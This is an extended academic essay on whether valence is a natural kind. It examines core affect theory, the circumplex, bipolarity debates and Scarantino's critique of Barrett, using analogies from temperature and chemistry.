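# Is Valence a Natural Kind? Core Affect, Subcortical Emotion Systems and the Reference of "Pleasure"

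## What valence is and what would make it a natural kind

Valence is the pleasantness or unpleasantness of an experience. Happiness has positive valence, while toothache and fear have negative valence. Psychologists commonly describe a feeling by its valence and its arousal, which is how activated or quiet the person or animal is. Researchers disagree about what valence is. James Russell and Lisa Feldman Barrett treat it as one dimension of core affect, an ever-present bodily and neural state from which people build their emotions. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held that mammals inherit seven emotion systems in the deeper parts of the brain, each with its own feeling. Philosophers have argued for much longer about whether different pleasures have anything in common.

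In one evening, a parent might eat a good dinner, play with a small child and wait for a phone call that will almost certainly bring good news. All three experiences are pleasant. They might share one property, as three puddles are all made of water. Or "pleasant" might work more like "expensive", which is true of both a violin and a divorce but gives us no information about what either consists of.

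Introspection can be read as evidence for or against a feeling common to all pleasures. Colombetti (2005), in *Appraising Valence*, cites Aristotle's remark that there are as many pleasures as there are pleasant activities. The philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded from this that a pleasant activity is not an activity plus a separate feeling of pleasure. Enjoying a friend's company does seem to feel different from enjoying a favourite dish. Barlassina, in *Valence*, repeats a joke whose point is that the pleasure of flowers is obviously different from that of an orgasm, but suspects that the joke is mistaken. Dinner and play differ in taste, movement and company, and those differences could explain why they feel different even if both were pleasant in exactly the same way.

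### Feelings, stimuli, actions and appraisals

States other than emotions can also have valence. Ortony (2025), in *The Challenge of "Defining" Emotions*, uses "affect" for all evaluative states, so every emotion is an affective state, but some affective states are not emotions. An emotion is about something specific, such as an event or a person, whereas a mood has no specific object and affects most of what a person experiences. Dejection about the failure of a bill in parliament is an emotion, but a low mood that the failure helped to cause is not about the bill. Ortony rejects the popular view that duration distinguishes moods from emotions, because some moods pass in minutes and some emotions last for hours.

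Ortony also makes valence a necessary condition of emotion, so a state that feels neither good nor bad does not count as one. He is proposing how scientists should use the word "emotion", so his condition is not evidence that all the states people ordinarily call emotions, including surprise, share a property.

The word "valence" first described objects rather than feelings. The German psychologist Kurt Lewin wrote of the *Aufforderungscharakter* of objects, roughly their character of inviting or repelling action, and in 1932 Edward Tolman proposed "valence" as the English term. In this sense, a tree has both positive and negative valence for a child who wants to climb it but is afraid to. Colombetti shows how later writers applied the term to behaviour, where positive means approach and negative means withdrawal; to feelings, where they mean pleasant and unpleasant; and to the appraisals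 behind an emotion, where they mean judging something good or bad. Others define valence by whether a person's goals succeed, or by moral standards.

Ordinary emotions can be positive in one of these senses and negative in another. Anger usually feels bad, but it drives people towards its target. Compassion is negative if valence depends on appraisal, since the compassionate person judges someone's condition to be bad. Richard Lazarus classed it as positive because it benefits social relationships.

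Colombetti's main example of the harm in mixing them is the work of the neuroscientist Richard Davidson. He presented evidence that approach goes with activity in the left prefrontal cortex and withdrawal with activity in the right. From this he often concluded that positive emotions as such depend on the left hemisphere and negative ones on the right. Anger does not fit this claim, as Davidson admitted, and neither does contentment, which is pleasant but involves no approach. Finding the brain basis of approach therefore does not by itself establish the brain basis of pleasantness.

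Stimuli raise a similar difficulty. The International Affective Picture System, a set of photographs many laboratories use to induce emotion, gives each picture a valence rating from 1 to 9. A picture of a corpse being dragged through a street scores 1.98, and one of a vomit-filled toilet scores 1.89. Walle and Dukes (2023), in *We (Still!) Need to Talk About Valence*, object that such ratings give little information about a viewer's emotion, and that a viewer who knew the dead man as a ruthless dictator might react quite differently. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) makes the related complaint that, in research on why bad things weigh more than good ones, most experimenters measure subjective evaluations, while their theories concern objective features of the stimuli.

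Researchers disagree about what "valence" means. Walle and Dukes sent an informal survey to the editorial boards of three emotion journals and to the mailing lists of affective scientists and philosophers, and received 175 replies. Respondents had to pick one of five descriptions of valence, and 79% picked "a subjective feeling of good or bad". They then rated their agreement with each description from 0 to 100. Congruence with goals and the tendency to approach or avoid each averaged about 40. About a third of respondents gave all five descriptions more than 10 points, and 71% gave more than 10 points to at least three. They also disagreed about whether pleasant and unpleasant are two ends of one scale or two separate scales.

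Walle and Dukes read the ratings as a sign of confusion beneath the apparent consensus, which seems a little strong. Ten points out of a hundred is a low threshold, and a scientist may well think that approach has something to do with valence without thinking they are the same thing. The respondents were also self-selected. Still, a majority of nearly four in five is a fair reason to treat the felt sense as central.

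Some theorists doubt that valence in this sense is a fixed feature of a feeling. Colombetti reports an argument by the philosopher Louis Charland that how good or bad an emotion feels depends partly on how a person attends to it, so its valence is not settled before the person attends to it. In *What Makes Emotions Positive or Negative?*, van Kleef and Sauter (2026) argue that specific appraisals, action tendencies and social functions explain the effects of emotions better than valence does. They would keep the term for meta-emotions, meaning how people feel about what they feel. In their view, people construct this valence by judging whether an emotion fits their goals and moral standards at the time. The valence of the parent's evening would then lie in the parent's judgment of the feelings rather than in the feelings themselves.

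### Essences and clusters

A natural kind is a category whose members belong together because of how the world is, regardless of how people sort things. Natural kinds support induction, so a chemist who measures the melting point of one pure sample of gold can expect other pure samples to melt at the same temperature. The category of objects weighing less than a kilogram supports little induction, because studying one member reveals almost nothing about the others.

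On the older, essentialist account, the members of a kind share an essence, a feature that makes them members of that kind. Every sample of water, for example, consists of molecules with two hydrogen atoms and one oxygen atom, and that composition explains much of how water behaves. An essentialist about positive valence must find a feature that all pleasant experiences share and that makes them pleasant. Barlassina asks what one would have to add to an experience that lacks valence to make it pleasant. This is a question about what pleasantness consists of, not what causes it.

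Living things fit this account badly. A dog with three legs, or one that never barks, is still a dog. The philosopher Richard Boyd developed an account that allows for such exceptions, which Taylor (2018), in *Emotions, concepts and the indeterminacy of natural kinds*, describes as dominant in discussions of biology and psychology. For Boyd, many natural kinds are homeostatic property clusters. Their members tend to share a large set of scientifically important properties, though a given member may lack some of them, and a mechanism, typically a causal one, keeps the properties together. In dogs, common descent, interbreeding and shared patterns of development keep the properties together, which is why an animal with a dog's teeth very probably has a dog's nose.

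For positive valence, the cluster might include feeling good, prompting an animal to continue what it is doing and to return to the same place later, and counting in favour of an option when the animal chooses. If one mechanism made these properties tend to occur together, positive valence would be a kind even if some pleasures lacked one of them. If eating, play and anticipation each had their own mechanism, and the mechanisms had little in common, there would be three kinds that English covers with a single word.

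### Whether there must be an answer

Taylor argues that for some psychological categories, there is no correct yes-or-no answer to whether they are natural kinds. He starts from two stalled debates. Daniel Weiskopf holds that concepts form a natural kind, partly because people store all of them in long-term memory. Edouard Machery replies that the rules of storage and retrieval probably differ between sorts of concept. Charland counts emotions as a kind because all of them are felt evaluations, but Paul Griffiths finds that category too broad to be useful. In each debate, both sides accept much the same facts and rely on criteria like Boyd's. Boyd's account cannot settle either debate because it does not specify how many properties make a cluster "large", how finely to describe those properties, or where one mechanism stops and the next begins.

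Taylor therefore looks at what psychologists predict and explain. One of his cases is a series of experiments on emotion in lambs. The broad idea that emotions are felt evaluations gave the experimenters a reason to expect emotional reactions in lambs at all. But the predictions they tested came from narrower categories. A sudden event should make a lamb startle and its heart speed up, and a novel one should make it turn and look. The broad category therefore contributes to the research, but only in the background, and nothing in psychological practice determines whether that is enough to make it a natural kind. Taylor concludes that, as psychology stands, it is indeterminate whether emotions are a natural kind. He means this as a claim about emotions, not about the limits of our knowledge, because he thinks a category's place in successful science is part of what makes it a kind.

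Much depends on that last premise, and a realist has grounds to resist it. Taylor accepts that, on his view, a category can become a kind when research changes, but water was presumably one kind of stuff before there were any chemists. Someone who rejects the premise can read the lamb experiments as showing only that psychologists have not found out yet. Taylor argues for indeterminacy about emotions and concepts, but only offers it as an option for other mental faculties, such as consciousness and perception. A parallel test for valence would be whether researchers can predict anything worth testing just from knowing that an experience is pleasant, or whether they need a narrower description, such as the pleasure of eating when hungry.

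### Four claims of unity

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests in *Valence and Value* (2018) that valence is a "unitary natural-psychological kind". But "unitary" can mean several things, and evidence that valence is unitary in one sense is often no evidence that it is unitary in the others.

*Descriptive unity* is the claim that all affective states fall on one scale from unpleasant to pleasant. Mixed feelings are the obvious difficulty. When a close friend gets the job you wanted, you may feel both glad and sorry. Some psychologists hold that attention switches between the two feelings, as it does between the duck and the rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. Colombetti takes seriously the alternative that the feelings blend, like the flavours of a sweet-and-sour dish, and such a blend has no place on a single scale.

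*Mechanistic unity* is the claim that one brain mechanism produces valence in all its instances. *Functional unity* is the claim that valence has one function in learning and choice, whatever mechanisms carry it out. Carruthers describes such a function in *On Valence* (2023), where valence is a common currency for intuitive decisions in humans and other animals. *Phenomenal unity* is the claim that all pleasant experiences share one felt quality.

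In a 2026 conference talk titled *Is valence a unitary and amodal natural kind?*, Krzysztof Dolega argues that theorists have confused two kinds: "valence", the felt character of experience, and "value", a general brain signal that lets a person compare options of any sort. He cites evidence that most of the brain responses that go with the pleasantness of tastes are not shared with those for sights, whereas the value signal, found in regions such as the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, is more general. If he is right, a parent's ability to choose between dinner and play is no evidence that the two feel good in the same way. Separate processing for taste and sight counts against mechanistic unity, but different mechanisms could still produce the same felt quality. Dolega also grants that felt valence and value involve overlapping brain regions, which makes them harder to tell apart.

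Conversely, the feeling can occur without performing its usual function. Barlassina describes rats with damage to the central nucleus of the amygdala, a region deep in the temporal lobe. Their faces still show the normal signs of pleasure at a salty taste, yet they refuse solutions with more than 0.2% salt. The two findings come from separate experiments, and a rat's face is only indirect evidence of what it feels. If we set these limitations aside, the findings suggest that pleasure can persist when it no longer leads an animal to consume what it enjoys.

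### The dimension and its positive end

"Valence is a kind" can mean that the whole dimension from unpleasant to pleasant is one real quantity, or that positive valence is a kind in its own right. Neither claim entails the other. Temperature is a single physical quantity, but hot things are not a kind, because a star and a cup of tea are both hot and share little else of interest. And if pleasure and displeasure each had its own mechanism, positive valence could be a kind while the dimension was only a convenient way of plotting two things on one line.

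On the PANAS, a widely used mood questionnaire, "positive affect" means positive valence combined with high activation, so a calm and contented person can score low. *There is no happiness in positive affect* (2024) recommends the name "positive activation" instead. Results about "positive affect" on the PANAS may therefore not hold for quiet pleasures.

Hedonists hold that only pleasure is good in itself and only displeasure is bad in itself. Whether positive valence is a natural kind matters to them because their theory assigns value to whatever "pleasure" refers to. If dinner, play and anticipation are pleasant because of three different properties, a hedonist has to say which of the three is good, or why all of them are.

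## How Russell and Barrett build emotions from core affect

Russell and Barrett give a reason why dinner, play and anticipation might share a property. Core affect is always present, so it feels more or less pleasant whatever a person is doing. Emotions such as fear and joy arise when core affect combines with perception, memory and concepts. Russell calls this view psychological construction.

### Alice and the bear

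Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, adapts an example from William James. Alice is walking through the woods when a bear steps into her path. She yells, freezes and then runs. The common-sense explanation is that the bear frightened her and the fear made her run. Russell denies that her fear is a single event inside her that causes the rest.

Alice has a core affect before the bear appears, probably a calm and mildly pleasant one. Russell compares core affect to felt body temperature. You can notice how warm you feel at any time, and you felt warm or cold before you knew the words. You cannot break the feeling into parts by introspection, though biologists can investigate what produces it. Like warmth, core affect is not about anything.

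Alice perceives the bear as upsetting. Russell calls this perceiving the bear's affective quality, which is its power to change core affect. A person can perceive this quality without feeling anything, as when a depressed patient sees that a sunset is beautiful but feels no better. But Alice's core affect becomes very unpleasant and highly aroused, perhaps even before she is conscious of seeing the bear.

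She then attributes the change to the bear. Attribution is usually automatic, and people can get it wrong because they have no direct access to the causes of their core affect. Russell cites experiments by Piotr Winkielman and colleagues, who altered people's core affect with stimuli they could not consciously see. The same change could appear as a mood in some circumstances and as liking for a drink in others. By the same reasoning, the parent waiting for good news might attribute some of the pleasure of anticipation to the dinner.

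Meanwhile, Alice works out how much danger she is in and what she can do about it. She decides to get away, and her body prepares for running. Russell does not think any action is unique to fear. People afraid of missing a flight hurry towards the airport, and those afraid of a fall in share prices buy bonds.

Alice may notice that she is afraid, which Russell calls an emotional meta-experience. She compares what is happening to her with a mental script of what fear is typically like, and finds a close match. Russell likens emotions to constellations. The stars in the Big Dipper are real, but an observer has to group them. He therefore predicts that no brain circuit or chemical is unique to fear.

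Core affect alone does not make an episode one of fear, because anger, jealousy, disgust and embarrassment can all occur with the same unpleasant arousal. Fear also does not always involve both displeasure and arousal. In a 2009 article, Russell gives thrill-seeking as an example of fear without displeasure and thinking about a distant danger as an example of fear without arousal, though he regards both as borderline cases. He also complains that critics misread him as dividing emotions by valence and arousal instead of by categories such as fear and anger.

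Moors (2017), in *Integration of Two Skeptical Emotion Theories*, compares emotion, as Russell understands it, to air. Aristotle took air to be a basic substance, but chemists found that it was a mixture and studied its gases instead. Moors accepts the comparison but argues that the components of an emotional episode have strong causal effects on one another, whereas Russell treats them as only loosely connected. If Moors is right, Alice's distress and her flight go together because of causal links between them, not because they fit an observer's script. On either view, pleasure and displeasure could still be real components of emotion, as oxygen is a real component of air.

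### Whether concepts come before or after

Russell thinks the concept of fear plays a role only when someone observes the episode, whether that is Alice, a passer-by or a scientist. Barrett thinks concepts help to cause what people do, as well as helping them to interpret it afterwards. In *Valence is a basic building block of emotional life*, Barrett (2006) argues that "because he was angry" may be the wrong answer to why one man punched another, and that a better answer would describe the affective and conceptual processes that produced the punch.

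Barrett and Miller (2026), in *Categorization is 'baked' into the brain*, place categorisation earlier still, proposing that the brain starts constructing a category before the relevant signals arrive. On the traditional view, the brain first detects an object's features and then matches them to a stored category. On their account, the brain uses past experience to form a rough plan for the organs and muscles, then expands it into detailed commands to the body and predictions of what the person will see, hear and feel. Incoming signals select among these predictions or correct them. The category "cat" therefore differs between someone about to stroke a cat and someone swerving to avoid one.

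On Barrett's account, Alice's brain would already be preparing ways of dealing with whatever is moving in the trees. Each would involve different demands on her heart and different expected sights and sounds, and seeing the bear would favour one of them. Categorising the situation would then shape both her running and her distress. On Russell's account, she could run in the same way without ever classing herself as afraid.

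Barrett and Miller support their proposal mainly with evidence from cortical wiring and recordings from neurons, which concerns categorisation in general and does not test what happens in fear. Work on memory loss bears more directly on emotion. Kristen Lindquist, Barrett and two colleagues reported in 2014 that losing semantic memory, the store of general knowledge and word meanings, impairs the perception of emotion but not of affect (paper listed on the Affective Science Lab's *Emotion* page). This would be expected if people need concepts to tell anger from fear but not good feelings from bad. The finding does not decide between Russell and Barrett, since both treat valence as more basic than emotion.

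### What Barrett takes valence to be

Barrett (2006) derives valence mostly from valuation, which is judging whether something is helpful or harmful. She describes core affect as a barometer of how a person stands in relation to their surroundings, and reports of feelings as its readings. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau (2009), in *Affect as a Psychological Primitive*, add that valence and arousal are features of one state rather than ingredients of it. People can attend to either one, but they cannot feel pleasant without being aroused to some degree.

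Barrett's later work puts more weight on allostasis, the process by which the brain anticipates the body's needs and prepares to meet them, as when it raises blood pressure before a person stands up. Barrett and Miller suggest that the brain may predict in order to use energy efficiently. They describe reward, threat and value as abstract features, meaning compressed summaries of many signals from the body and the world. No sense organ detects threat directly, for example. Because their subject is categorisation, they say more about how the brain could represent something as rewarding than about why reward feels good.

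In *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, Lindquist (2026), who has often written with Barrett, is more explicit about valence. Lindquist suggests that valence depends on how well the brain's internal model fits its present environment. A good fit would feel pleasant, while a poor fit would bring uncertainty and feel unpleasant. Arousal would come from the bodily activity that the brain predicts and from the signals involved in learning from errors. Lindquist offers this account only as a possibility.

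Lindquist's suggestion differs from Barrett's 2006 idea, because a model can be accurate about something harmful. A patient who has had the same painful treatment ten times knows very well how the eleventh will feel. To explain why the treatment still feels bad, a defender of the suggestion would have to say that the model includes what the body needs as well as what is likely to happen.

There is some evidence that the state of the body affects how pleasant people feel. Lindquist cites findings that hungry people feel worse after a frustrating situation, and that people feel less negative after a stressful speech if they have taken propranolol, a drug that blocks some of the body's arousal. Wormwood (2025), in *Affective and Emotional Experience in Daily Life*, reports that people tend to feel more negative and more aroused when they are more aware of their bodies. This is a correlation,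 and feeling bad may itself draw attention to the body. The propranolol finding is better evidence of a causal influence, but a cause of displeasure need not be what displeasure consists of. Feldman, Bliss-Moreau and Lindquist, in *The neurobiology of interoception and affect*, acknowledge that scientists lack a clear account of how physical signals from the organs become feelings, and propose their own model.

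In a rival theory by the neuroscientist Edmund Rolls, an emotion is a state that a rewarding or punishing stimulus produces, and it gives an animal goals to act for. *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related* (2025) objects that Barrett does not base her theory on rewards and punishers, and that her emphasis on sensing the body fits poorly with the evidence. Barrett could answer the first objection by pointing to valuation, which already sorts things into rewarding and threatening. But her theory would then rely heavily on valuation to explain valence, and less on the body.

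### The circumplex

Psychologists usually draw core affect as a circumplex, a circle with valence on the horizontal axis and arousal on the vertical one. The evidence for it comes mostly from questionnaires. Researchers ask many people to rate how well words such as "elated", "calm", "tense" and "gloomy" describe how they feel, then calculate how strongly the ratings of each pair of words correlate. For example, people who call themselves elated also tend to call themselves cheerful and tend not to call themselves gloomy.

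Factor analysis is a statistical method for finding a few underlying dimensions that would reproduce most of the correlations between the words' ratings. It gives each word a score on each dimension, called a loading, that measures how closely the word's ratings follow that dimension. When researchers plot the words by their loadings on two dimensions, the words form a rough circle. Russell reports that studies since the 1950s have repeatedly found two broad dimensions, whether people described their current mood, remembered an emotion or reacted to photographs.

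A single feeling is a point on this map. Suppose both scales run from −1 to 1, and someone who feels good and slightly energised has a valence of 0.6 and an arousal of 0.3. The angle from the pleasant end of the horizontal axis is the arctangent of 0.3 ÷ 0.6, or about 27 degrees. The distance from the centre, which researchers can treat as the intensity of the feeling, is the square root of 0.6² + 0.3², or about 0.67. Someone at −0.6 and 0.3 has an equally intense but unpleasant feeling, at an angle of about 153 degrees. These calculations assume that a unit of valence is comparable to a unit of arousal, which the ratings do not establish.

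In an ideal circumplex, the correlation between two words is the cosine of the angle between them. Words that lie close together have a correlation near 1, words directly opposite each other have a correlation of −1, and words at right angles are uncorrelated.

However, factor analysis does not determine where to draw the axes. Any two perpendicular lines through the centre reproduce the correlations equally well. If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, one runs from excited to gloomy and the other from tense to calm. The psychologists David Watson and Auke Tellegen preferred axes like these. Russell cites a study in which he, Barrett and Michelle Yik found that several leading models, including Watson and Tellegen's, describe the same space in different ways.

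The choice of axes matters for deciding whether valence is a real quantity. Russell discusses Tory Higgins's theory that living up to one's ideals produces excitement and falling short produces sadness, while doing one's duty produces comfort and failing in it produces agitation. These two contrasts lie along the diagonals of the circumplex. If a separate process produced each diagonal, valence would be a convenient summary of the two and not a basic dimension. Researchers need evidence other than ratings to show that valence is the better choice. Russell mentions the startle reflex, which varies with the valence of both photographs and recorded sounds.

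### One scale or two

On a bipolar model, pleasure and displeasure are opposite ends of one scale, so feeling better is the same as feeling less bad. On a bivalent model, they are two scales, and a person can be high or low on both at once. An apparently simple way to choose between the models is to ask people how happy and how sad they are. If happiness and sadness are opposites, their ratings should have a correlation of −1, but in practice the correlation is often much weaker.

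Russell and Carroll (1999) reply that a bipolar model does not always predict a correlation of −1. The prediction depends on the questionnaire's response format, the period it covers and the words it uses. For example, a person's mood on five days might be −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 on a single bipolar scale. If the person rates happiness and sadness separately, with zero meaning "not at all", the happiness ratings are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2, and the sadness ratings are 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their correlation is about −0.56, even though both sets of ratings reflect the same scale without error. Careless answers would bring it closer to zero.

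The period matters because someone can be very happy and very sad in the same month without being both at once. The choice of words matters because the negative scale of the PANAS measures unpleasant activation, which is about 90 degrees around the circumplex from the pleasant activation that the positive scale measures. A bipolar model therefore predicts a correlation of roughly zero between the two scales. Once they allow for both effects and for measurement error, Russell and Carroll find little evidence that feelings people traditionally regard as opposites are independent.

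Mixed feelings are a harder problem. In discussing whether the scale is bipolar, Russell cites a 2001 paper by Jeff Larsen, Peter McGraw and John Cacioppo. He holds that a person is always at exactly one point on the circumplex, so he must explain how one point could stand for both gladness and sorrow when a friend gets the job you wanted. You might be switching rapidly between the two. Or, using his distinction between core affect and affective quality, you might feel low while recognising that the news is good, in which case only the sorrow would be a feeling. Researchers cannot distinguish these possibilities from a true mixture with a questionnaire that asks how glad and how sorry you are, which is one reason they have also looked for answers in the brain.

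Some results favour a compromise. The project page *Dimensional space of human emotions* reports factor analyses of people's emotions in response to stories, to videos and in real life. Valence and arousal emerged in all three. The real-life emotions also yielded a separate factor for negative affect, which we would not expect from a single bipolar scale, but this factor did not replace valence.

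### What people attend to

Barrett found that people also differ in how much they emphasise valence when they describe their feelings. Her participants rated their emotions many times over several weeks of daily life, and in some studies she ran a separate factor analysis for each person instead of pooling everyone's answers. Across eight studies, every participant conveyed in their ratings how pleasant or unpleasant they felt, apart from the few exceptions expected by chance.

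In their ratings, some people used "angry", "sad" and "nervous" almost interchangeably, to mean that they felt bad. Barrett says that such people have a high valence focus. One student recalled feeling a mixture of maybe anger, confusion and fear about the attacks of September 11th, 2001, and concluded, "I just felt bad". Another student distinguished an initial sadness from the anger that followed, "because you can't do anything with the sadness".

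Differences like these could affect the dispute about bipolarity. People who use "excited" to mean only "good" and "nervous" to mean only "bad" will rate the two as opposites. Those who also pay attention to arousal will rate them as less strongly opposed, because both are energetic states. The correlation researchers find between such ratings may therefore depend partly on who is in the group.

Barrett argues that calling the second student better at reading her own emotions assumes there are distinct states of anger and sadness to be read, when no instrument can confirm which of them a person is in. A sceptic could make a similar point about valence. Words like "sad" and "happy" partly mean "unpleasant" and "pleasant", so a factor analysis of how people use them may reflect only what the English words mean. Barrett answers that facial movements, voices and bodily responses also vary with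 valence, and that people with a high valence focus are more sensitive to positive and negative information in other tasks. These findings make it unlikely that the valence factor is only a fact about vocabulary.

Self-report can therefore support the single scale of descriptive unity, and it does so best when the questionnaire lets people report feelings that don't fit that scale. If people can only move a slider between "bad" and "good", they can't report a mixed feeling, however common mixed feelings are.

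Ratings cannot establish that one mechanism produces every pleasure, or that all pleasures share a felt quality. A hotel guest can give the bed, the breakfast and the view four stars each, though good beds and good views have little in common. Barrett and Bliss-Moreau trace their view to Wilhelm Wundt, a founder of experimental psychology, who used the same dimension of pleasantness but denied that pleasure and displeasure were uniform. He thought it absurd to suppose that a toothache, an intellectual failure and a tragic experience are unpleasant in exactly the same way. Even if he was right, a person could give all three the same rating.

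## Whether constructionists can treat core affect as a natural kind

Barrett tests emotions more strictly than by asking whether people can rate them on a scale. In *Are Emotions Natural Kinds?* (2006), she argued that fear, anger and the other familiar emotions are probably not natural kinds, and suggested that core affect might be one. If she is right, psychologists have a reason to build their science on core affect, and there is a strong case that valence is a real property. The philosopher Andrea Scarantino replied that her standard counts against core affect even more than it counts against fear.

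### The case against fear and anger

Barrett describes two criteria for a natural kind. The first is that its members share a set of observable properties that occur together. All instances of anger, for example, should have a characteristic facial expression, pattern of heart activity and way of acting. The second is that its members share a causal mechanism, whatever they look like. An angry driver who yells and shakes a fist and an angry manager who sits silently through a meeting would belong to one kind if the same brain mechanism produced both reactions.

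She finds that emotions do badly on the first criterion. People who report sadness tend to report fear and anger too, so a questionnaire about one of these emotions often measures little that is specific to it. Measurements of people's faces, bodies and behaviour do not reliably correlate as the criterion requires.

For the second criterion, Barrett compares two reviews of brain-imaging studies, from 2002 and 2003. In one, 60% of fear studies showed activity in the amygdala, and in the other, fewer than 40% did. In the later review, anger was linked to the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, a region behind the eyes, in more than 80% of studies, but in the earlier one it had no consistent location. The link between fear and the amygdala is also hard to interpret, because new or uncertain stimuli can activate the amygdala too. Barrett accepts that researchers with better instruments might one day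 find distinct mechanisms. In the meantime, she proposes that anger and fear are categories people impose on what they perceive.

She says much less about core affect. In her view, self-reports, facial movements, voices, bodily responses and brain activity all seem to support a general affective system, which may be present at birth and shared with other mammals. She calls the evidence that core affect is a natural kind "suggestive" and adds that "the critical experiments have yet to be done".

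### Scarantino's reply

Scarantino (2009), in *Core Affect and Natural Affective Kinds*, holds Barrett to her second criterion. The argument has six steps:

1. A category can be a natural kind in the essentialist sense or in the causal sense of Boyd's property clusters.
2. The variability of fear shows that no property is common to every instance of it. This rules out fear as a kind only in the essentialist sense, because one mechanism can have different effects in different circumstances.
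3. The essentialist sense is unsuitable for psychology, so psychologists should judge both fear and core affect by the causal criterion.
4. Core affect covers every combination of valence and arousal. It therefore includes all cases of fear, anger and joy, along with sleep, fatigue and quiet concentration.
5. These states have no cluster of useful properties in common. What psychologists learn about core affect in sudden terror will tell them nothing about core affect in fatigue.
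6. Core affect therefore supports no useful inductions and is not a natural kind. It is a worse candidate than fear.

Research on rats illustrates the second step. A rat turns towards a distant threat, freezes when the threat is near, and fights or flees when it is about to strike. A single mechanism for dealing with threats could produce all three behaviours. But some of Barrett's evidence concerns the mechanism itself, not just the outward signs of fear. If activity in the amygdala were what made a state fear, it should appear in nearly all studies of fear, but the two reviews found it in about half. This counts against that view without refuting it, because brain scans can miss weak activity or fail to separate small neighbouring regions.

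Scarantino agrees with Barrett that fear, in the ordinary sense of the word, is not a natural kind. English speakers use "fear" both for sudden alarm and for an unconscious fear of failing, and discoveries about one may not apply to the other. The psychologist Paul Ekman described affect programmes, which are fast, inherited patterns of response to recurring problems such as escaping a predator. Fear in this narrower sense could still be a natural kind. Scarantino recommends splitting both emotions and core affect into smaller categories until researchers find ones whose members have enough in common.

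A constructionist can object to the fourth step. Russell treats core affect as an ingredient of Alice's fear, so her fear is not a member of the category "core affect", just as a soup is not a member of the category "salt". Soups and seas have little in common, yet what a chemist learns about the salt in one applies to the salt in the other. Similarly, the differences between terror and fatigue do not show that the core affect in them differs in any important way. Scarantino sometimes avoids this problem by comparing only the core affect in each state. But then he needs evidence that findings about core affect in one state do not apply to core affect in another, and the variety of the states does not provide it.

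He also considers a defence based on the contrast between good and bad feelings. A review by John Cacioppo and colleagues concluded that bodily responses differ more clearly between positive and negative emotions than between individual emotions. Scarantino takes no position on whether the face, behaviour and brain follow the same pattern. If they do, he says, positive emotion and negative emotion may each be a natural kind, but core affect would still not be one, because it includes both.

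### The comparison with temperature

An argument like Scarantino's would also succeed against the category of things that have a temperature. That category includes glaciers, frying pans and stars, and a physicist who studies a glacier learns almost nothing about frying pans. This is no objection to temperature, because physicists make interesting predictions from how high an object's temperature is rather than from the fact that it has one.

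The pressure of a gas in a sealed, rigid container is very nearly proportional to its absolute temperature, so P₁/T₁ = P₂/T₂. Heating the gas from 300 to 330 kelvin raises its pressure by about 10%. The same rule works for helium and nitrogen. Temperature is a magnitude, meaning a property that comes in amounts, and the laws that involve it relate its amounts to the amounts of other things.

Scarantino's argument therefore counts against core affect as a category but leaves open whether valence is a real property. Although nothing follows from the fact that terror and fatigue both have some valence, something might follow from one being more unpleasant than the other. Barrett's comparison of core affect to a barometer fits this reading. Every place on Earth has an air pressure, so meteorologists have no use for the category of places with an air pressure, but they use differences in pressure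 to predict the wind.

The comparison with temperature also helps with the worry that different mechanisms may produce valence. In a simple gas, temperature depends on the average energy of the moving molecules. The radiation inside a hot, empty oven also has a temperature, although radiation contains no molecules. Physicists treat these as one magnitude because two systems at the same temperature exchange no net heat when they can exchange energy. Similarly, different neurons could produce the pleasantness of dinner and of play, and it could still be the same kind of pleasantness. But researchers would need a test for valence comparable to heat flow. Choice is the obvious candidate, since a parent can trade some of the dinner for more time with the child. However, if Dolega is right that the brain compares options using a general value signal that differs from felt valence, such trades would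 measure that signal instead of valence.

A number can be useful without measuring a basic magnitude. Wind chill combines air temperature and wind speed into one figure, which predicts how quickly bare skin loses heat. When the air is at 2°C and the wind is 40 kilometres an hour, the wind chill is about −5°C, but a bottle of water left outside will not freeze, because temperature and wind affect it differently from warm skin. Valence could be like this. A person's rating of how pleasant an evening was might predict whether they will want another one, even if the pleasures of food and play differ in all their other effects. To show that valence is more like temperature, constructionists would need to find that equal amounts of it have similar effects whatever produced it, other things being equal.

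If constructionists treat valence as a magnitude, defenders of fear could reply that fear also comes in degrees, and that scientists should study amounts of fear instead of the category. Barrett could then no longer argue that valence is real and fear is not on the ground that only valence is a natural kind. She would have to show that we can make better predictions from how unpleasant a state is than from how frightening it is. The review by Cacioppo and colleagues gives her some support for predictions about the body. It would not help her much with behaviour, which is often much easier to predict if we know that someone is afraid and not merely miserable.

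### Whether positive affect is a kind

A constructionist could instead accept Scarantino's concession and claim only that positive affect and negative affect are natural kinds. The most detailed argument for splitting core affect is in Martinez Bedard's (2008) master's thesis, *Is Core Affect a Natural Kind?*, which Scarantino supervised. Martinez Bedard argues that valence as a whole is not a natural kind, because its two ends have different properties and probably different mechanisms. This goes further than Scarantino's argument, which concerns core affect as a whole.

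Some of the evidence comes from the face. Pleasant pictures tend to activate the zygomatic muscle, which people use to smile, and unpleasant ones the corrugator muscle, which people use to frown. Infants show the same contrast when they smile and cry. People also blink more at unpleasant pictures than at pleasant ones. In a study of diaries kept by nuns, those who used more positive emotion words lived longer. As evidence of a mechanism, Martinez Bedard cites studies that associate positive emotion with the left side of the brain and negative emotion with the right, and a patient who, after losing part of the right temporal lobe, responded normally to pleasant stimuli but not to unpleasant ones.

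The evidence from the two hemispheres is weak. The review that Martinez Bedard quotes links the left side to approach and the right side to avoidance. The thesis treats approach and avoidance as positive and negative valence, a step Colombetti criticised in Davidson's work. One patient cannot settle the question, especially as surgeons removed tissue that has several functions.

The contrasts in the face and the blink reflex are better supported, but a single magnitude could explain them. A thermostat can use one temperature reading to control both a heater and an air conditioner. Similarly, smiling and frowning could depend on different muscles while the brain tracks one quantity that runs from bad to good.

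Two kinds can also lie along one scale. Water's properties change abruptly at 0°C, where ice becomes liquid, and at 100°C, where liquid becomes steam. If positive affect is a kind in a similar way, researchers should find an abrupt change in properties near the neutral point. Martinez Bedard notes that the studies compare the extremes of the scale. Such comparisons cannot distinguish an abrupt change in the middle from a steady change along the whole scale.

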